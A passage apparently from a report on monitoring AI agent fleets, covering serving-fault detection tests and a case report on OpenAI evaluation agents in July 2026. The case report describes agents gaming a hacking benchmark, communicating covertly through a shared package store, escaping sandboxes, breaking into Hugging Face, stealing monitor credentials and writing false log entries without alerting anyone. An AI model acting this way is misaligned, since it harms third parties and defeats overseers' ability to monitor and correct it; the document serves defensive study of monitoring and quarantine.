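Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty changes and switched to an exact method for choosing the most probable tokens, which is slightly less efficient. It added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. The programmer Mike Hearn, whose comment InfoQ reprints, was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software separately, and thought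 Anthropic relied too heavily on evaluations. His criticism seems fair for the third bug, which was in one small, testable step.

### A similar failure in 2026

The Claude Code bug of spring 2026, which kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, also passed the tests. According to Anthropic, the checks that missed it included human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by its own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most sessions that staff ran from the command line. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

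Clearing the reasoning also stopped the service from reusing stored results from the previous turn, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. A chart of how often stored results were reused, with previously idle sessions shown separately, might have revealed the fault without anyone judging the quality of an answer.

In both years, the test conditions differed from what customers had. Anthropic's remedies in 2026 included having more staff use the exact public version, testing every system prompt change on each model, and releasing risky changes gradually. It also reran its automated code review on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

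The delay damaged customers' trust. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. These users were right that there was a fault, but users had also complained about Claude 3 in 2024, when Anthropic found nothing wrong. Complaints are therefore a good reason to run a test, but the test must be able to show whether the service has degraded.

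### Comparing random answers with a reference

The simplest test is to send the same prompts regularly and watch for changes. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that repeats its whole test suite every day to detect changes within 24 hours. *Token Arena* (2026) uses 1,024 fixed prompts to compare an *endpoint*, the address at which a company serves a model, with the model developer's own service. It converts the difference between their token probabilities into a score out of 100. An endpoint that scores at least 99.5 counts as faithful, and a score below 95 suggests the company has altered the model.

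A single changed answer means little, because a healthy model also gives different answers to the same prompt. The auditor has to compare many answers from the suspect endpoint with many from a reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a *two-sample test*, which estimates whether two sets of samples could have come from the same source. Their test has four steps:

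1. Collect several answers to each prompt from the reference and from the endpoint.
2. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Calculate the distance *D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*. Here *A* is the average similarity between two reference answers, *B* is the average between two endpoint answers, and *C* is the average between one of each.
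4. Mix all the answers, divide them at random into two new groups and recalculate *D*. Repeat this many times. If random groups rarely give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the endpoint differs.

Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still", and the endpoint answers with "the cat ran off" and "the cat ran away". If each word is one token, *A* and *B* are both 0.75, because three of the four words match. *C* is 0.5, so *D* is 0.5. If both sources were the same, *D* would be about 0 on average. But there are only three ways to divide four answers into two pairs, so the real grouping would have the highest *D* a third of the time by chance, and the test needs more answers than this.

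The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt. The changes included hidden watermarks and *quantization*, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer digits to save money. The test detected a mild reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers much less often. It distinguished most pairs of different models every time, but some pairs within the Llama family only about 75 percent of the time.

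Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11. The most expensive audit cost 93 cents. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would have. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, but the paper discloses this and the method is open for others to repeat.

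A flag means that the output is different, but not necessarily worse. On coding problems, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. Two endpoints can also be equally bad in different ways. Anthropic's bugs would have counted as changes under this test, but so would a harmless improvement.

Later audits have found similar differences. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to companies that resell access to other firms' models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" answered differently from OpenAI's. Moonshot AI checked other companies' deployments of its Kimi K2 model and found that some matched the tool use of its own deployment only 61 to 72 percent of the time.

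Customers can rarely obtain a reference for a model whose weights are secret. As *From Models to Services* (2026) points out, they can only compare the model's endpoint with its own past output. An operator that holds the weights can run a trusted copy on separate hardware as a reference.

### One bad server in a large fleet

These audits look for a fault that affects every request. A fault on a few servers is much harder to detect when the test mixes their answers with everyone else's. If a fraction *e* of requests reach a faulty server, the formula for *D* gives

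*D* (mixed) = *e*² × *D* (faulty server alone).

When 16 percent of requests are bad, the distance is 2.6 percent of what it would be if all of them were, and the auditor needs roughly 40 times as many answers to detect the problem. When 0.8 percent are bad, the distance is more than 15,000 times smaller than if all of them were, so a customer would have had almost no chance of detecting Anthropic's routing bug this way in its first three weeks.

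An operator can avoid the problem by testing each server separately, since a faulty one then shows its full distance from the reference. Customers can't choose a server, but they can look for irregular results. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes an external audit that distinguishes lasting differences from intermittent ones, which can arise when only some of the routes behind an endpoint are faulty.

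### Tests that use a single token

Testing every server regularly requires a cheap test. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the token they drew, which gives much more information than the token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They average the logarithm of each token's reported probability over many requests, then compare two periods by the average change per token.

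For example, if three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 last week and −0.3, −1.8 and −4.3 this week, they changed by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the distance is 0.2. A shuffling test like the one above then checks whether chance could explain that distance.

The table compares this method with two others on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. *AUC* is the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The costs are for one set of requests an hour at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

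| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

At these prices, an operator could check 1,000 servers every hour for $140 a year. The method could detect a single step of extra training on one example. In live use, it compared one day's 24 samples with the next day's, so it doesn't detect changes instantly.

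Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. They had no way to confirm these changes. Two companies replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply. The researchers needed a strict rule for reporting changes because a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, run hourly, would produce 438 false alarms a year on one healthy endpoint.

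Only 23 percent of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, report token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a method that doesn't need them. They set the *temperature* to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token. For most prompts, the answer is then the same every time, and a small change in the model does not alter it. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and even a very small change can switch which one the software chooses.

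The method sends many short prompts three times each and keeps any that produce more than one answer. It then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to build a reference, and three times each in every later check. If a prompt that used to give two answers now always gives the same one, the model has probably changed.

Three samples from one prompt are weak evidence, because a healthy server that gives each of two answers half the time will give the same answer all three times in 25 percent of checks. If the five prompts vary independently, all five will produce three matching answers by chance in only 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent, of checks.

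In tests on nine altered models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best rival that also used only the output text cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. In live use, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirms one of these, in which the company replaced a Mistral model with a newer one.

### Recomputing an answer from the same random seed

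All these tests use special prompts, but an operator may prefer to check the answers that customers received. Replaying the agent to check them is difficult because the model writes partly at random and its arithmetic is hard to reproduce exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) largely solves this problem by sharing the random numbers and tolerating small errors in the arithmetic.

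A model gives every possible token a score. Common serving software then adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. A checker with the same weights, text and seed can therefore work out which token should have won:

1. Run the finished text through a trusted copy of the model to obtain the scores at each position.
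2. Add the random numbers that the seed produces.
3. Subtract the total for the token that the server actually chose from the highest total. The result is 0 if the two agree.
4. Average this gap over many tokens, with a limit on extreme values, and compare it with the average for healthy servers.

Suppose the trusted copy gives token A a total of 5.4, token B 5.3 and token C 1.2. A server that chose B may just have rounded differently, since B is only 0.1 below A. If it chose C, which is 4.2 below A, something is probably wrong.

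More than 98 percent of tokens normally match exactly. Detecting severe quantization, to 4-bit numbers, took about 300 tokens, with almost no errors. A milder change, which reduced precision only in the model's stored working data, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that picked one token in a hundred at random from the 32 most probable, and the method detected it in Llama 3.1 8B. Since many answers contain 300 tokens, an operator could check each conversation separately for severe faults, without averaging bad conversations with good ones.

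Checking a text takes less compute than generating it, because a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one. The operator needs to check only a sample. But the method requires the weights and the seed, so customers can't apply it to a model whose weights are secret.

A second version compares compressed records of the model's internal activity and needs only two tokens to detect the severe quantization. However, it checks only how the model processed the text, not whether the software sampled the tokens correctly. It could therefore have missed Anthropic's third bug, in which the software discarded the best token after the model's calculation.

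Cryptographic proofs would avoid the need to trust anyone's copy, but they are far too slow. According to *From Models to Services*, one system takes up to 15 minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Each proof covers a single pass through the model, and Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

An agent's tools also complicate replay, because a web search may return something different an hour later. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes recording the original result and feeding it into the replay. The checker then repeats the step several times and accepts it if the median difference is within a set tolerance. This tests whether the agent's output is consistent with the recorded result, but not whether the search really returned that result.

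### Harmless differences and the limit they set

A healthy model may give different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt through the same model and software 1,000 times and got 80 different answers.

The main cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 has the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but add millions of numbers, so the order still affects the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. In some models, the batch can also affect which parts of the network process each token.

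Most of these differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The two answers then continue from different text and may diverge completely.

This variation limits what any test can detect, because the operator has to set the alarm threshold above it. When Karvonen and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and pooled data from two types of Nvidia chip as "healthy", their standard score could no longer reliably detect a slightly raised temperature or a bug that occasionally chose between the top two tokens at random. Both became detectable again when the server and the checker used the same type of chip. Running the same model on a different software package, with no deliberate change, produced differences about as large as the mild reduction in precision, so the operator has to decide whether such a difference counts as a fault.

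Tests run from outside the service have the same limit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that small changes in temperature were undetectable and that detecting lower precision depended on the prompt and the model. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study in which output tests did not reliably detect quantized models or cases where a company substituted another model for only some requests.

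A separate reference for each type of chip and software gives the most sensitive test, but the operator has to record it while the servers are known to be healthy. If Anthropic had recorded one for its TPU servers on August 27, 2025, the reference would have included the effects of two of the bugs, and later checks against it would have found nothing unusual.

### Processors that miscalculate without an error

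A faulty chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains that chips have protection against many faults, but some circuits lack it. In a cluster with thousands of chips, even rare faults happen often enough to matter.

A large model runs on a group of tens of chips, so one faulty chip can affect every instance running on that group. If one chip in 10,000 is faulty and each copy of the model uses 32 chips, about 0.3 percent of the groups would contain a faulty chip. The other groups' results would still match, so testing each group separately, or repeating a calculation on a different group, could identify the bad one.

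*TrainSDC* (2026) gives measured rates for a detector that works during training. It planted errors in two small models and raised an alarm for 71 percent of them in one model and 63 percent in the other. Size mattered a lot:

| Numbers corrupted at once | Detected in Llama 3.2-1B | Detected in Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

There was one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps, or 0.061 percent. At that rate, a training run of 100,000 steps would have about 60 false alarms. This is acceptable because the system responds to an alarm by repeating the step, which takes little extra compute. These detection rates are for planted errors and don't measure how often real chips fail.

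Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that corruption sometimes looks just like harmless rounding noise and sometimes disrupts training or leaves lasting changes in the weights. A chip that fails while serving customers affects only the instances that use it, but if corruption during training goes unnoticed, every copy receives the changed weights, making the fault a common-mode failure.

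### Drift within a long session

A server can pass every test while an instance on it gets worse, because the tests start with an empty context. For example, a prompt in a new session could not have triggered the 2026 Claude Code bug. An operator has to test old sessions as well as new ones to find such faults.

Copying a session makes this possible without disturbing the customer's work. The operator can save the context after 10, 50 and 200 turns, start several test instances from each version with simulated tools, and give them all the same task. The share that still follow the original rules measures *task adherence* at each point. Suppose 19 of 20 copies from turn 10 ask for approval before deleting a file, but only 8 of 20 from turn 200 do. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and since the weights and servers are the same, the cause must be in the context.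 Testing Summer Yue's agent this way before and after compaction would probably have made it obvious that the agent had lost the instruction to wait.

Changes in a model's internal activity could provide an earlier sign. AcMAS measures how far this activity is from normal, and an operator could plot that distance for each turn of a session. But a healthy session's activity would also change if it moved from planning to programming to writing a report, so the operator would need to compare the session with healthy ones of similar length that involve similar work.

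Restarting an instance with an empty context removes drift that was only in the context. The new instance may still pick up a bad habit from the old one's notes, although in Vaid's experiments handing over only the notes removed most of the effect.

AcMAS steers the activity back towards normal, which keeps the session's work and corrected many poisoned replies in tests. Steering seems less suited to drift from missing text, because it changes how the model processes its context but can't restore the instruction that Yue's agent lost. The operator would have to put the instruction back, preferably from a copy stored outside the conversation.

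### Faults that pass the tests

An instance may behave normally on every test prompt and still do badly at one task. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Groq's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text and general conversation but failed on coding, so an auditor who tested only the first two would have approved it. Claude Code's length limit similarly passed Anthropic's pre-release tests.

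A short test that reads only the first token can miss a change that makes answers end too early. Tests at a temperature of zero may run different code from ordinary requests. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround, for example, applied only at that setting. A dishonest company could also recognise test prompts and send them to a better model.

Replaying real conversations covers the tasks customers bring, but like the replay in *PeerReview*, it can't reveal that an instance has obeyed an injected instruction. It also misses any fault in the shared weights.

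Tests of the work itself can find such faults, but only if they include the kind of task that the instance fails. Suppose an instance handles 1,000 kinds of task equally often and fails at one of them. A set of 100 randomly chosen tasks has about a 10 percent chance of including that kind, and a 95 percent chance requires about 3,000 tasks. Reviewing finished work where a mistake would do the most harm, such as payments and software releases, may therefore find more serious faults than spreading the same number of checks evenly.

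## Case report: OpenAI's evaluation agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents had drifted from their task while trying to pass a test, and hundreds of them were working together to find a way to cheat on it.

The case is unusually well documented. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report, and on the same day METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Together, the two reports give dates for most of the occasions when somebody could have stopped the agents.

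### The test and the agents

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability.

From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had its own *sandbox*, a sealed software environment without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. But the sandboxes all fetched software packages from one internal store, and agents discovered they could leave messages for each other there. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between July 8 and 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

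About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never planned to release. The other 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of similar size.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. They concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

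### Warnings before and during the attack

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Posted the first message, asking for a missing file | Nothing |
| Late May | Used the board and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw an agent doing both |
| June 27 | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders investigated an alert but let the test continue |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the package store until it failed | Responders rebuilt the store, which erased the board |
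| July 8 | Started a new board | Nothing |
| July 11 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 13 | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face had locked them out |
| July 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated an alert and began the shutdown |

The June 27 alert was the best early opportunity to intervene. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and understood that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test. One likely reason is that a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert from it is easy to dismiss.

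When the store failed eight days later, two groups of OpenAI staff had already seen the board. The company had noticed the problem and identified its source, but the leaders in charge of the response, who could order a quarantine, did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. The technical report says only that they could have.

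### Why clearing the message board failed

The work of July 5 and 6 was fairly thorough as a response to an ordinary break-in. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaw that had allowed the access, and built a new store. These steps happened to erase every message.

The tests resumed on July 7, and the first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 UTC that day. By 00:06 on July 8, an agent had reached the internet. At 16:01, agents posted the first message on a new board, using a different feature of the same store. Later that day an agent started another board there, which became the main one. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it.

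The responders had removed the messages but left most of the conditions that had produced them. Every agent could still write something in the store that the others could read. Many of the tasks were still impossible, which gave agents a reason to look for help.

The research model had also changed. OpenAI had trained it while agents had the old board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during the run. The habit was therefore probably in the weights, where restarting instances could not remove it.

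Stopping the most active agents would not have been enough either. Something close to this happened by accident on July 12. At about 01:30, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis had classed as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, but the board was still there, and on July 13 some of the remaining agents gained administrator access to the rebuilt store. Later, another group of agents found the board and adopted a message-signing method that the first group had developed.

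Coordinators could also hand their work to other agents. The agent that started the main board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. For a time, this second agent sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Quarantining the first agent after the handover would have changed little, because its notes were already on the board, which worked like the shared files in the epidemic model.

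On July 19, in a separate test run, agents running on a third model searched a part of the shared storage that anyone could read. They found material earlier agents had left there, including the means to create new administrator credentials, and used this material to regain administrator access without repeating the earlier break-in. The third model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model but had different later training.

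To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to clean or rebuild the store again before the next run, whichever model that run used. Quarantining only the two models that had attacked Hugging Face would not have been enough, nor would revoking the old credentials, since the agents could make new ones. But OpenAI had not yet noticed the break-in of July 13, so it had no reason to clean or rebuild the store.

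### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise in its security records. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), several related signals revealed the intrusion. However, according to TryHackMe, a site that teaches computer security, the system did not raise the alert's priority or call the on-call team, which delayed the response.

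The agents had about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to a summary in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents averaged about 160 actions an hour, so even a short delay in responding gave them time for many more. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that severe ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

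Hugging Face had no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning and didn't know which model they ran on. It could only observe what they did to its systems, but it locked them out six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test. This supports the case for monitors that examine agents' actions as well as what they write.

Hugging Face then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from its logs, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own hardware. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

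When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its data were safe. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it already had. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that this was how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package store in its records. An operator investigating its fleet may therefore need logs from the systems its agents reached, because the victim may have the clearest evidence of where an attack came from.

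### Shutting down the test and the model family

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of accounts connected with the store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine that ran part of the store. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool, which agents might be able to use to interfere with it, so an operator should keep a monitor's credentials out of the fleet's reach.

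OpenAI then extended the quarantine in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Blocked new runs, disabled 311 repositories in the store that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| By July 23 | Shut down all work that used the research model's family and locked its weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
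| July 29 | Found and shut down another saved version from the same family |

The steps taken on July 19 and 20 dealt with the running agents, their communication channel and their accounts. Later steps dealt with the weights, because new instances of the research model and models derived from it were likely to behave the same way.

Quarantining a model family requires a complete list of its saved versions. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. It found another version the next day, ten days after the shutdown began. This version was rarely used, which probably made it easier to overlook. An operator that relied on traffic to find every copy could miss a version that nobody was running.

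The quarantine also limited the investigation. METR could read the agents' records, but neither it nor OpenAI's own researchers could run the research model, so they could not test whether a different prompt, or tasks that all had solutions, would have prevented the attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol remained in public use, with system prompts and filters that the test agents lacked. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal prompt and software. The same weights can therefore be far more dangerous in one setting than in another. But even a hundredfold reduction in July, from 700 attackers to seven, might not have been enough, since a single agent started the main board.

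### Which instances went wrong

Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, and those that did were far from a random sample. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

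An operator can know both before a test begins. If the agents were spread evenly over the tasks, monitoring only those with unsolved tasks would have covered 22 percent of the fleet and probably most of the agents that joined the board.

Using the board was an even better predictor of joining the attack. METR found that of 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. If OpenAI had quarantined all 533 when the attack began, at most 53 would have been agents that were not about to take part. Few detectors could be that precise in a fleet where bad instances are rare.

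These agents had already spent hours on a board devoted largely to cheating, so the figure doesn't mean that 90 percent of all instances would have joined an attack. Most understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI quotes others that did the same. Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private data set, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. METR found that such objections rarely had much effect on what agents did.

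None of the agents alerted a human. METR searched its transcripts and found three to six agents that had considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it. If each of the 1,200 agents had acted independently with a 0.25 percent chance of alerting a human, at least one would have done so about 95 percent of the time. Each agent's true chance was therefore probably lower, though copies of one model may not act independently.

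Google DeepMind's agents objected to their peers' cheating much more often than OpenAI's agents did, but they had a feedback channel, and OpenAI's agents had no obvious equivalent. OpenAI's agents could also consult many other agents on a board, and some raised their concerns there instead.

### Tracing the agents afterwards

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as the names of systems the agents attacked. The search missed most of the agents involved. OpenAI later took about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and could trace only 25 percent of them to these transcripts.

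A second search, for the board's location in agents' records, returned 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. METR then chose 100 messages from the board at random and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a particular agent. To find the members of a group like this, an operator should probably start with the channel they share, because agents with no obvious part in the damage may still have helped to plan it.

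Even with good records, the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

METR lists this as a weakness of its own investigation. The analysis agents made mistakes that sometimes took a long time to find, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. For example, one summarised an attempt to make a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no case of deliberate deception but could not rule it out. Using another company's model as a reviewer would have reduced this risk.

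Some activity records were also unreliable. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of its transcripts, but OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

### Would a monitor have caught it in time?

A *chain-of-thought monitor* reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alert if it finds signs of misconduct. Before the incident, OpenAI ran such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI has since concluded that its current system would have caught the agents early and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

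This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating and hacking. METR found that they tried to mislead the automated scorer but found no sign that they disguised their reasoning. OpenAI also ran a sample of the transcripts through another safeguard, a model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

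But the test of the monitors is weak evidence, because OpenAI's investigators already knew what the agents had done and had improved the monitors' ability to detect these kinds of behaviour. They tested the system running in August rather than the one OpenAI had in July. A monitor tuned this way is likely to do well on the incident that prompted the tuning, and may do much worse on a different one.

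The result also has no reported false-alarm rate. That rate could be high, because OpenAI says it sometimes wants agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones.

Paging responders on July 10 might not have stopped the attack. On June 27, they had an alert and a largely correct explanation of it, but they let the test continue. OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

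For a more convincing test, OpenAI could finalize the monitor's design before running it on incidents its designers had not studied and on many ordinary runs. It could then report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

A much simpler check might have worked as well. Software could have revealed the unusual use of the package store by comparing new entries with a list of real packages, without reading any agent's reasoning. By July 20, the part of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had shared. From a sample of the rest, METR estimated that fewer than 5 percent looked like ordinary use of a package store.

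## Practice: identifying, isolating and restoring instances

After an alert, an operator has to connect the suspicious action to an instance, stop that instance without stopping the others, and resume its work. The OpenAI technical report describes how one company responded in July 2026 and what it has changed since. Much of the other published work consists of research proposals and official guidance, and the guidance recommends measures without showing how many operators follow them.

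### An identity for each instance

Before the July incident, OpenAI gave many of its research agents the same credential for the package store. The agents needed it to download software and also used it to write on their first message board. The credential showed that a request came from an approved agent, but not which agent had sent it.

If 1,000 instances share one key and one of them goes wrong, revoking the key stops them all, but leaving it valid lets the bad instance continue. The operator could first give new keys to the 999 healthy instances, but that requires knowing which instance to leave out, and the store's records show the same key for all of them. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work when it rebuilt the store in early July.

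Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose in *IDs for AI Systems* that every instance have its own ID, which they compare to the tail number that identifies one Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history. Existing identifiers are too coarse, because a key for an online service usually identifies only a user or a device, and a user account doesn't distinguish between two agents working for the same person.

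The proposed ID consists of a unique string and information about the instance, such as its earlier incidents, its system prompt or the other instances it has started. A record of the instances it has started would be especially useful in a quarantine, because a compromised director may already have passed its instructions to a dozen subagents. A signature can expose an invented ID, but the software must also tie each ID to the right instance's output, or a bad instance could use a healthy one's ID. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now and warn of privacy risks.

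Governments have since issued similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys. Operators should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key not in it. In a fleet of copies, each instance needs its own identity and keys. If an operator read "each agent" as "each kind of agent" and gave 10,000 copies of a billing agent one identity, the problem of the shared key would return.

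The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked for views on how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and on whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task. The questions appear in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI), offers a summary of the replies and still invites comments.

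Operators don't have to wait for the result, because suitable tools already exist. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the project's staff, mentions SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs their own identities. It also describes common habits that work against this, such as lending agents a person's own passwords or giving them long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains a copy. Many agents run only briefly, yet their credentials may remain valid long afterwards.

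Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage a compromised instance can do, but they don't cut it off immediately. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes that a monitoring system automatically revoke a compromised agent's identity. The agent then can't renew its certificate, and new connections fail once its current certificate expires. Revocation takes effect immediately only if the systems the agent contacts also check a live list of revoked identities. Without that check, an instance with a 15-minute certificate could keep its access for up to 15 minutes after revocation. OpenAI's agents took about 160 actions an hour inside Hugging Face, so 15 minutes would have given them time for about 40 more.

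### Records that connect an action to an instance

An operator needs one set of records of what each instance read and wrote, and another of what happened on the computer, such as which programs started and which files changed. Budzyn and colleagues point out that the computer's records can reveal a suspicious command but not whether a user asked for it, an injected prompt triggered it, or the model made a mistake. If every entry in both sets carries the instance's ID and the time, an investigator can match entries from one set to the other.

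The instance must not be able to change these records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in environments where they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. They also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with the system logs.

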